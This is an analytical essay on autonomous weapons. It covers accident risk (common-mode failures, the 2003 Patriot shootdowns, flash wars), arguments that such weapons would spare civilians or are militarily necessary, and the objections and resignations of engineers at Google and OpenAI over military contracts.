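In a common-mode failure, one fault makes many copies of a system fail in the same way at the same time. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In 2011 a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over its 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators at once. It would have been extremely unlikely for 12 generators to break down separately on the same day.

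In an invented example, each of a thousand weapons has a 1% chance of making one wrongful strike. If the errors are independent, the average number of wrongful strikes is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. If instead there is a 1% chance of a single fault that makes every weapon carry out one wrongful strike, and otherwise none do, the average is still 10.

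| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful strikes | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 100 |
| Chance of no wrongful strikes | About 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of 20 or more | About 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 | Effectively zero | 1% |

An army that looked only at the average number of wrong targets hit would think these two fleets equally safe. The first will almost certainly kill some people wrongly, but will almost never hit more than about 20 wrong targets. The second will usually hit none, but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a catastrophe.

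Real fleets would fall somewhere between the two. Suppose the average number of wrongful strikes stays the same, but nine-tenths of it comes from isolated errors and the rest from a 0.1% chance that a shared fault causes a thousand at once. Identical software doesn't guarantee identical failure, because something has to trigger the fault in each weapon. An odd shadow might affect only one drone, but a type of truck common in the area, a bad software update or a false command from an intruder could affect them all.

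Shared faults are also harder to find by testing. If the fault appears only in conditions that occur on one day in a hundred, the army learns little more from testing all thousand weapons on a single day than from testing one. Trials on 100 separate days would still have a 37% chance of missing it. If the conditions never occur at the test range, no number of trials there will find it.

If the army used the weapons repeatedly, with a 1% risk of catastrophe in each operation, the chance of at least one catastrophe would pass 50% after 69 operations, assuming nobody found and fixed the fault first. Scharre takes a similar point from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in systems with many interacting parts and little slack between them, unforeseen failures are rare in any one year but inevitable in the long run. Perrow called these failures "normal accidents".

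Perrow's theory is better at explaining why accidents happen than at predicting how many there will be, and some organisations have made them very rare. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and by 2003 it had lost only one more, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that many countries' armed forces could keep up the same discipline with autonomous weapons. He is probably right about cheap drones, which armies buy in bulk and modify in a hurry.

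### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented accidents with a highly automated weapon happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, was used in that war mainly to stop short-range ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none caused damage. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft. The three dead were Kevin Main and David Williams of the Royal Air Force and Nathan White of the US Navy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

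Main and Williams were flying a Tornado back to their base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As they descended, a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which attacks radars. The battery's crew believed it was coming straight at them and fired.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered a coded query from the battery, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded a second, simpler set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on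 the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. They had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

The British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. ARI puts the time at less than ten seconds, but the investigators' figure deserves more weight because they had the flight recorder and the witness statements. They thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in what they saw as self-defence, according to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those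 rules among the causes of the accident.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any launch. A Patriot still shot down White's F/A-18 Hornet on 2 April, killing him.

Accounts of his death conflict. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor detected the Hornet and hit it.

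The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different explanation, given by Central Command. According to Central Command, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the Hornet itself for an Iraqi missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The Defense Science Board noted that the data on these incidents were often too poor to determine the exact causes.

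If Central Command was right, the case weakens Scharre's claim that human variety protects against mass error, because three groups of people made the same mistake and each treated the others' reports as independent confirmation. People who share training and equipment can also fail in the same way, though it is hard to imagine a thousand crews doing so within minutes.

The shootdowns made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The rate was tiny when measured against all the chances for error, since coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Scharre uses this to show how misleading a small probability can be. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter would attack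 about 100 of them in a million encounters.

Hawley traces part of the problem to software that Patriot's automatic mode inherited from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower down, in crowded skies where it was far easier to misidentify something. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, and says that he urged caution about the automatic mode without success.

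After the Hornet was shot down, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Patriots launched nothing more in that campaign. Scharre's main lesson is that people failed to prevent either shootdown but did prevent a third, whereas a Patriot that nobody could switch off might have kept firing. That is plausible for the Tornado, since the conditions that led to its shootdown could easily have recurred. Still, the deaths of three airmen are good evidence only of how such accidents start. They also show that, because of automation bias, a human operator may do little to prevent such accidents when a crew has learned to trust the machine. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would have required new software, displays and training.

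### Flash war

An accident could also grow if the other side's weapons respond to it. Scharre calls this a "flash war", in which automated systems on opposing sides react to each other and escalate faster than people can intervene.

He takes the idea from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in a few minutes. US regulators found that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and that high-frequency trading programs had driven prices down further by reacting to the sale and to each other. Other researchers disputed parts of this explanation, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Most analyses agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

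Such an accident might begin in a crisis, with armed drones from two countries patrolling the same stretch of sea. One drone wrongly classifies a sharp turn as an attack and fires. The other side's drones return fire as programmed, the first side's remaining drones fire back, and dozens of weapons are fighting before an officer on either side has made a decision. Neither country could rule this out by testing in advance, because each keeps its software secret and can test only its own.

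Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015 they tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that no referee can halt a war. Opposing forces would have to build pauses into their own weapons, and each would worry that the other side's weapons might not pause.

The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a share can change hands in a fraction of a second but drones have to fly to their targets. Only weapons already armed and within range could fire, and the fighting would die down once they had, unless leaders chose to send more. The comparison also understates the danger, because the Dow recovered most of its loss that same afternoon, while the loss of a ship would be permanent.

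Leaders' next decisions would therefore matter most, and they might have to make them with little time and bad information. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre argues that a machine in Petrov's place would have followed its instructions, though he doesn't claim to know what Petrov's superiors would have done if Petrov had reported a real attack.

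There is no known case of a flash war, and Scharre doesn't estimate how likely one is. The most worrying possibility is a flash war between nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* warns that autonomous conventional weapons could be destabilising if they threaten an opponent's nuclear forces or command systems, or even seem to. A skirmish between drones might then look like the start of an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces.

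### How far physical limits cap the damage

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that people should worry more about autonomous cyber-weapons, which can copy themselves, than about physical autonomous weapons. A physical weapon that escapes control still needs people to maintain it and resupply it with fuel and ammunition, so they consider a single rogue platform "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. They add that people can fit even the most powerful weapons with physical controls and overrides.

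This claim is mostly right about a single machine, and it rules out the film plot in which a robot fights on indefinitely. The cap on deaths is roughly the number of weapons in action, times the attacks each can make, times the deaths per attack. Fifty small drones that explode on impact and kill at most two people each can't kill more than 100. An accident with them would be terrible but below the threshold for a mass-casualty killing. The cap is lower if the drones have batteries that run out quickly, or if they hunt submarines or warships far from any civilians.

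With a thousand such drones, the cap rises to 2,000 deaths, even though each drone is unchanged. The actual death toll could come near that cap only if the drones shared a fault. An army could lower the cap by launching the drones in batches of 100 and checking the results of each batch before sending the next, but it would lose some of the speed and surprise that made a large swarm attractive.

Physical controls also work better on weapons that people can reach. Scharre notes that today's supervised autonomous weapons are mostly on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where someone can disable them by hand. The only way to stop a drone 50 miles away is to send it a signal. An intruder who had taken control of the drone might also block that signal, in which case its operators would have no way to stop it.

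Small magazines and small fleets limit accidental deaths least when one hit can kill many people. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal killed thousands. A small warhead that hit a similar plant by mistake could in principle cause a disaster far out of proportion to its size. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. A single ship caused those deaths in a single engagement, so a small magazine or fleet offers little protection against mass-casualty accidents with air-defence weapons.

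The *Vincennes* shootdown also shows that human error kills. People decided to fire, and they misread information that the ship's computers had recorded correctly. People still make such mistakes with much newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the reasons as numerous and partly systemic. If autonomous weapons made fewer such errors, refusing to use them would lead to more deaths.

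This objection is strong if the concern is total wrongful deaths over many years, but weaker if the concern is a single catastrophe. Suppose 2% of soldiers' strikes are wrongful, compared with only 1% of machines' strikes. If soldiers err independently, a thousand of their strikes would include about 20 wrongful ones, and almost never more than 35. Machines would halve the average to about 10, but if all their errors came from one shared fault, there would be a 1% chance that all thousand strikes were wrongful. Someone could reasonably prefer either, depending on how much of the machines' error was shared, which nobody has measured for weapons in combat.

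An accidental attack could also lead to more deaths after the weapons run out of ammunition. If it killed another country's soldiers or civilians, that country's government might not believe it was an accident and could retaliate.

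## The view that autonomous weapons would spare civilians or are needed for defence

Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and confusion. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army partly funded, believes that machines could kill fewer of them. Officials and generals more often argue that an army without autonomous weapons will not be able to defend itself. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

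### Arkin's argument

When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier may not know whether it holds a bomb or a frightened family, and waiting to find out could kill him. A robot could wait, because the army would lose only a machine if the car exploded. Arkin puts this reason first in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*.

A robot also would not kill to avenge dead friends. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to see what they expect to see, which he thinks helped cause the *Vincennes* shootdown, and that machines need not have this flaw. They could combine data from more sensors than a person can, and faster. Robots that served alongside soldiers could also record and report misconduct, and their presence alone might discourage some of it.

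His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines who served in Iraq. About 10% said they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or had hit or kicked a noncombatant. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Among soldiers, 45% did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, and among marines the figure was 60%. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

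The survey suggests that the human standard is low, although the mistreatment it counted was damage, kicks and blows rather than killing. It can't show that machines would do better. Arkin had tested only a prototype of his system, in simulation, and he listed daunting unsolved problems, such as telling fighters from civilians and recognising soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Recognition software has improved greatly since he wrote, but in early 2026 Anthropic still argued that leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, as SecurityWeek reported.

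Several of the advantages Arkin describes don't require autonomy. A pilot who steers a drone from another country isn't in danger either, and an unarmed robot can carry sensors and cameras. Arkin replies in part that drone crews have misused their weapons too, so distance alone doesn't make people careful. The benefits that most need autonomy are freedom from emotion and the speed of machine judgment.

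Arkin's conclusions in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* are more modest than those of many people who cite him. He expects machines to outperform soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily". He is considering their use for narrow tasks alongside human troops in wars between states, not in the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. He supported a moratorium until the weapons could meet international standards, and said he would not oppose a ban if the world's governments wanted one. But he thinks armies might have a moral duty to use a machine that proved better at sparing civilians, just as Human Rights Watch had urged them to use precision-guided bombs in cities.

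### The humanitarian case in Geneva

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW's expert group, makes a broader case. It lists five ways in which autonomy-related technology could protect civilians:

- Mines and shells can disable themselves once they have served their purpose.
- Software can find civilians in hours of surveillance video.
- Better models can predict how much damage a strike will do.
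- Weapons that find and track their targets can hit them more accurately, with smaller warheads.
- Robots and automatic defences can spare troops from having to fire back in a hurry.

One example is the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in the Vietnam War. American aircraft attacked it for seven years, in hundreds of sorties, before a few new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Because these bombs were more accurate, fewer were needed, which reduced the chance of hitting something else.

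This is good evidence of precision, but people chose the bridge and aimed the lasers. Most of the paper's other examples are semi-autonomous weapons or aren't weapons. The closest to full autonomy are a cluster bomb whose parts search for armoured vehicles and a land-based version of the Phalanx gun, which shoots down rockets and shells. None of the examples tests whether civilians are safer when a machine, rather than a person, decides whom to attack.

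CROWS, a gun mount that soldiers operate by remote control, has programmable no-fire zones, which suggests a possible compromise. Software of this kind can block a person's shot but cannot start an attack, so it could prevent some of the crimes that worry Arkin while leaving a person to choose every target.

The United States restated its case in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It warned that new bans could hold back "smart" weapons and favour "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more. It also argued that automatic logs would help investigators, and that autonomous systems could give commanders time to gather information before they strike. It cited Phalanx, the Aegis naval defence system and Patriot as precedents that states have used for decades. Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, which weakens it as an example.

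CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) had made a related point, that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of the limits of today's technology. That is a fair reply to people who object only that the weapons are inaccurate, but it doesn't answer Russell, whose worry about deliberate massacres grows as the weapons improve.

### More attacks could outweigh safer ones

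Arkin argues that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians in each attack. Russell (2015) replies in *What if* that, even if this is true, total civilian deaths would fall only if armies made the same attacks, in the same places and numbers, as they would have made with soldiers. He compares this assumption to expecting armies to use cruise missiles only where they once used spears.

Total civilian deaths equal the number of attacks multiplied by the average number of civilians killed in each. If an army makes 100 attacks that kill four civilians each, 400 die. If new weapons halve the deaths per attack but the army attacks five times as often, 500 attacks kill two civilians each and 1,000 die, which is 2.5 times as many as before.

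The table gives total deaths as a multiple of the old total.

| Deaths per attack | Same number of attacks | Twice as many | Five times as many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall by half | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Fall by 80% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fall by 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The number of attacks could also fall, as it did at Thanh Hoa once laser-guided bombs were used there. If one accurate attack replaced ten inaccurate ones and killed half as many civilians as a single inaccurate attack, total civilian deaths would drop by 95%. Neither side can show whether the total would rise or fall until someone measures both the number of attacks and the civilian deaths per attack.

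The claim that autonomous weapons would spare civilians appears to be unmeasured. There seems to be no published field comparison of civilian deaths per attack between weapons that choose their own targets and soldiers who do the same job. Evidence from guided bombs suggests that accuracy can help spare civilians a great deal when people choose the targets well.

Indirect evidence suggests that armies use precise weapons in very large numbers once they become cheap. A Pentagon official estimated in July that Ukraine will produce six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. An American programme with $1.1 billion in funding expects to order slightly fewer than 200,000 by February 2027, or roughly $5,500 of funding per drone.

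These figures make it hard to believe that the number of attacks would stay the same if an army no longer needed a pilot for each drone. But they don't show how much it would rise, because people still pilot most of the drones, many never reach a target, and some replace artillery shells that an army would otherwise have fired. The fivefold rise, like the halving of deaths per attack, is only an illustration.

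In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) also doubts that owners would always keep a robot's "humanitarian setting" at 100%. He thinks it inconsistent to say that well-trained soldiers obey the law so badly that robots could do better, while trusting dictators and terrorists never to misuse the robots. This objection counts against the general claim that autonomous weapons would make war more humane, but it is weaker against Arkin, who claims only that machines could outperform soldiers in "comparable circumstances" and never relied on the good behaviour of dictators. Arkin does acknowledge that armies may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders, and robots without that ability would not stop a commander who wanted a massacre.

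### Jamming

Military officials usually base their case for autonomous weapons on defence rather than on sparing civilians. In September 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an Air Force conference that American troops must expect autonomous systems to hunt them while the enemy jams their communications. Harper (2026) reports in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* that he pointed to drones in Ukraine that use computer vision to keep flying towards their targets after losing their communications link.

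Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's presidential office, went further in April, saying that adding more drones no longer solved the problem because both sides had reached the limits of existing control technology. According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment*, Budanov wants systems that can "identify targets and manoeuvre independently".

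Jamming breaks radio links, but autonomy is not the only remedy. Russia began to field drones on fibre-optic cables in 2024, and Euromaidan Press (2025) explains that the cable keeps the pilot connected despite jamming. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, called such drones a key strike tool in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine overcomes critical obstacle to using fiber-optic drones* (2026). But the cable's length is limited, so it can't help with a strike hundreds of miles behind the front.

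Long-range strikes need some automation, but the weapon does not necessarily have to choose its own target. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jamming would eventually make satellite navigation impossible across both countries (Gwara Media, 2026). A drone could then navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images and look for the one refinery an officer had picked. It would still be semi-autonomous, as would the drones Caine described if their pilots chose the targets before the link failed.

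The argument for full autonomy is strongest when the target moves and operators can't communicate with the drone. A missile launcher may have left by the time a drone arrives, and under jamming no person could tell the drone where to look next. A weapon that searched the area by itself might find the launcher when a drone guided by cable or sent to a preselected target could not. This is a substantial military use, but a much narrower one than the claim that jamming requires autonomy suggests.

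Ukraine also wants to protect its drone pilots, because Russia has formed a unit to find and kill them. Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine in 2025 that he wanted operators to be able to control battlefield drones from any city in the country, and that autonomy would come at a later stage. Longer-range control links would provide much of that protection while keeping a person in charge of each attack.

### Speed

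Some attacks leave no time for anyone to choose targets. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. According to The Republic, he said a human operator might not be able to tell what to aim at, and that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. In another of his scenarios, recounted in Pirate Wires, hundreds of drones descend on a military base while the people there are asleep, and a defence system uses a laser to stop them.

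According to Michael, Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for both cases, though it generally objected to its models powering fully autonomous weapons. He rejected case-by-case exceptions because he could not predict every use the Pentagon might need over the next 20 years. That is a reason to want a flexible contract, but it doesn't show that unforeseen uses will be as urgent or as safe as stopping a missile in space.

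The speed argument is convincing for missile defence, which can even help keep the peace. The United States argued in its 2024 submission that destroying incoming weapons gives leaders time to consider their response, when they might otherwise have to strike back at once. This effect, the opposite of a flash war, is plausible as long as the machines fire only at the incoming weapons and not at whoever launched them.

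Speed is a weaker reason to remove people from defence against slower drones. Ukraine has scaled up interceptors that people fly remotely over long distances, and they have already shot down aerial targets, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (2026). One pilot per interceptor may stop being practical when hundreds of drones arrive together. The case for removing people therefore depends on how many attackers each defender faces, as well as the attackers' speed.

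Several American allies have backed legal wording that could take account of these differences. In 2023 the United States and six other countries, including Britain and Japan, proposed draft articles under which it can be lawful to rely on a machine to select targets, depending partly on how well the machine is expected to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that Czechia and the three Baltic states had joined the sponsors by 2025. On a strict reading, a missile 90 seconds away would justify much more automation than a truck that a pilot could attack with a cable-guided drone. But under the articles, the army that wants to use the weapon makes that judgment.

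### The fear of falling behind

Even a government that disliked autonomous weapons might want them if it expected its enemy to have them. Fedorov said in July 2026 that only armies with cheap, intelligent and mass-produced weapons would survive, and he expects battles between autonomous drones. Caine said the advantage would go to whoever could see, understand, decide and act first. Two rivals that reason this way will both build the weapons, even if each would feel safer in a world where neither had them.

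Russell thinks this is a reason for a treaty. He compares a country that insists on its freedom to build autonomous weapons to a driver who insists on the freedom to use both sides of the road. He cites as a precedent the American decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons, which he attributes to self-defence. President Nixon's advisers had warned that an arms race would give many other countries weapons that could threaten the United States.

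The biological weapons precedent is less reassuring than Russell suggests. The Soviet Union joined the treaty that followed and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Biological weapons were also of little use on the battlefield, so the United States gave up less than Ukraine would if it abandoned a weapon that could hold back an invasion. A government could also hide an autonomous drone more easily than a germ factory, because the drone may differ from a lawful one only in its software.

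Still, the fear of falling behind is a reason not to give up the weapons unilaterally, but not a reason to reject a treaty that binds both sides. To reject the treaty as well, a government must also argue that its rivals would cheat and that the cheating would be decisive. Russell accepts that some people would cheat, but finds it absurd that a few home-made drones could defeat a superpower. He also notes that a treaty on lethal weapons would leave countries free to build autonomous defences against robots. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States, Russia and Israel gave a different reason for opposing treaty talks in November 2026, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

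Ukraine has a stronger case than most countries for needing autonomous weapons. Yet its official rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage of interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The rules may not last, and a Ukrainian engineer has described an earlier attack in which drones chose their own victims. But the rules show that a country can fight for its survival without officially giving up human verification.

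### Missiles, vehicles and people

Officials who argue that autonomous weapons are necessary mostly cite examples that involve objects. Michael's scenarios concern a missile and a swarm of drones. The Cipher Brief reports that he also told senators that machines are needed to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and said that different uses would carry different levels of risk. None of these examples requires a weapon that looks for people.

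Fedorov offers a harder case. He thinks sensors, drones and machine guns on automated turrets could replace much of the infantry at the front, which would save Ukrainian lives. The guns would have to shoot at people. But a cable can connect a fixed gun to an operator in a bunker, so jamming need not break the link, and soldiers on foot approach slowly enough for the operator to look before firing. The remaining reason for autonomy is a shortage of operators, which is a serious problem for an outnumbered army, though one person could watch several turrets and approve their shots.

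Necessity is therefore a much better argument for weapons that stop missiles and drones than for weapons that hunt people. It also partly justifies weapons that search for tanks or missile launchers in places where a communications link to an operator is impossible. Such weapons would be of limited use to someone who wanted to kill a crowd. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The words "in practice" matter because a weapon that officially hunts trucks or missiles could still hit a convoy of refugees or an airliner.

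## Why engineers and researchers resigned or objected

Since 2018, engineers and researchers at Google and OpenAI have resigned or protested over their employers' work for the US military. A few warned about mass killing, but more often they objected to the terms of a contract or to how their employer had agreed to it.

### Project Maven

American drones record far more video than analysts can watch. Under Project Maven, Google used AI to detect and identify objects in the footage. Maven was not a weapon, and people still decided what to attack. But Castelino (2018) wrote in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that the work could improve the targeting of drone strikes and help make fully autonomous strikes possible.

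Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, drew her colleagues' attention to the project in an internal blog post. Many engineers feared that the technology would help single out targets for killing, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work because "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen people resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition.

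Some of those who left were unhappy with their managers as well as with the drone work. Wccftech's *Google Goes Through First Known Mass Resignations as Employees Quit* quotes one who had grown "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns. Another could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google, and so saw no reason to stay.

The protest led Google to decide against renewing its Maven contract, which ran until 2019. An executive told staff of the decision in June. Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, though it would keep working with armed forces in other ways. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

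### Laura Nolan's reasons

Press accounts differ about what Laura Nolan, the best-known of those who resigned, did at Google. In a 2022 interview with Mozilla's Internet Health Report, she says she was a staff site reliability engineer, a job that involves keeping large computer systems running, and led a team responsible for part of Google's cloud infrastructure. In late 2017 a colleague told her that her team would have to help build "air gapped" data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, so that Google could process classified information. When she asked why the company wanted something so complex and expensive, he told her about Maven. So Google wanted her to work on the project's computing infrastructure, and she did not build the image-recognition software or any weapon.

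Her first objection was to surveillance. As she understood the plans, the system would track everyone in an area in near real time, and a user could click on a house to see a timeline of its inhabitants' contacts. She pointed to a 2012 report on a part of Pakistan where people were afraid to go to funerals or send their children to school when drones were overhead.

Nolan took her concerns to nearly every senior person she could reach. Google's leaders mostly presented the work as support for American troops. She suspected they really wanted a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, which she believed was worth $10 billion.

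Google's AI principles pleased many campaigners but were the last straw for her. They ruled out AI weapons but allowed surveillance that respected "internationally accepted norms", and she thought no such norms existed. She called the weapon "the tip of the spear" because a lot of surveillance and analysis comes before each use of force, and Google wanted to sell both.

Nolan then joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and made a more technical case in *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, starting with the limits of testing. A program's behavior depends on its state, which includes the current value of every variable it uses. Thirty variables that can each be on or off allow more than a billion combinations, and real programs have far more variables. Engineers usually test software from a fresh start, when its state is predictable, so they may never see a fault that appears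 only after hours of use.

War makes this worse, in her view, because AI does badly in unfamiliar surroundings and when people try to fool it, and armies constantly deceive each other and change tactics. She also argues that every computer system can be hacked, and that if nobody is directly controlling a weapon, an intruder might change its behaviour without anyone noticing at once. She says that requiring a person to approve each attack would not fully solve the problem because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, and cites the Patriot accidents as an example.

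Parts of this argument would also count against systems that are not autonomous weapons. Airliners run on software that nobody can test completely, and an enemy can hack a remotely piloted drone. Nolan accepts that engineers know how to write safety-critical software, but says that research on doing so for autonomous systems was at an early stage and might never succeed. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, which makes the most pessimistic version of that claim hard to defend. But other road users seldom try to trick a taxi into hitting someone, so her point about deception still applies to weapons.

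In 2019 Nolan warned that autonomous weapons might set off a "flash war" by accident, destroy a nuclear power station or "cause mass atrocities", according to Computing's *Autonomous weapons could 'accidentally' start the next world war, warns ex-Google engineer*. Futurism's *Deadly Glitch* gives her example of weapons that pick up unexpected radar signals in the area they are searching. Such a weapon might mistake a hunting party for enemy fighters.

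She did not want to ban guided missiles or anti-missile defences, which she described as "under full human control". That description overstates human control over Phalanx and over Patriot in automatic mode, though such defences are easier to justify because they mostly fire at objects and people nearby can switch them off.

Nolan warned of something that could happen but did not say how likely it was. Her warning closely resembles Scharre's argument about accidents, so it shows that an engineer with long experience of computer failures found that argument convincing, but it adds no new evidence about how weapons perform.

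### OpenAI's contract and Caitlin Kalinowski

By 2025 the leading AI companies were working for the Pentagon again. That July, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

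In early 2026 the Pentagon sought to put AI companies' models on its classified networks under an "any lawful use" term, which bars a supplier from forbidding uses that the government considers legal. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI announced a deal on 27 February.

OpenAI said it had kept three "red lines", which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* (2026) reproduces. They ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

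The contract language was less absolute. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI quotes a clause that allows the military to use its system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law and established safety procedures. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the restriction doesn't itself require a human to approve an attack.

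OpenAI also claimed that the contract locked in the current laws on autonomous weapons, so later rule changes would not loosen its restrictions. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concluded from the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that this claim appeared to be wrong. If it is wrong, the Pentagon could weaken the restriction by rewriting its own policy.

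OpenAI's better argument was that its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that it operated itself, and not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. Running only in the cloud makes the models much harder to use in a weapon that has lost its communications link. An officer could still use them to produce long lists of proposed targets, although OpenAI's monitoring might catch some forbidden uses.

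Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement reflected the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). However, a commander can be responsible for a swarm's attacks without having authorised any of them individually.

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI about a week later. She had joined in November 2024 from Meta, where she built the Orion augmented-reality headset. In her resignation statement, she said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, and called her objection a governance concern first, because OpenAI had rushed to announce the deal before defining its safeguards.

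Early reports called Kalinowski OpenAI's head of robotics. OpenAI corrected this in a statement added to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), saying that she had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, but did not lead the division or its engineering and was not a researcher. The correction matters for anyone who cites her as an expert on robot weapons, but it has little bearing on her complaint about how the company made a decision.

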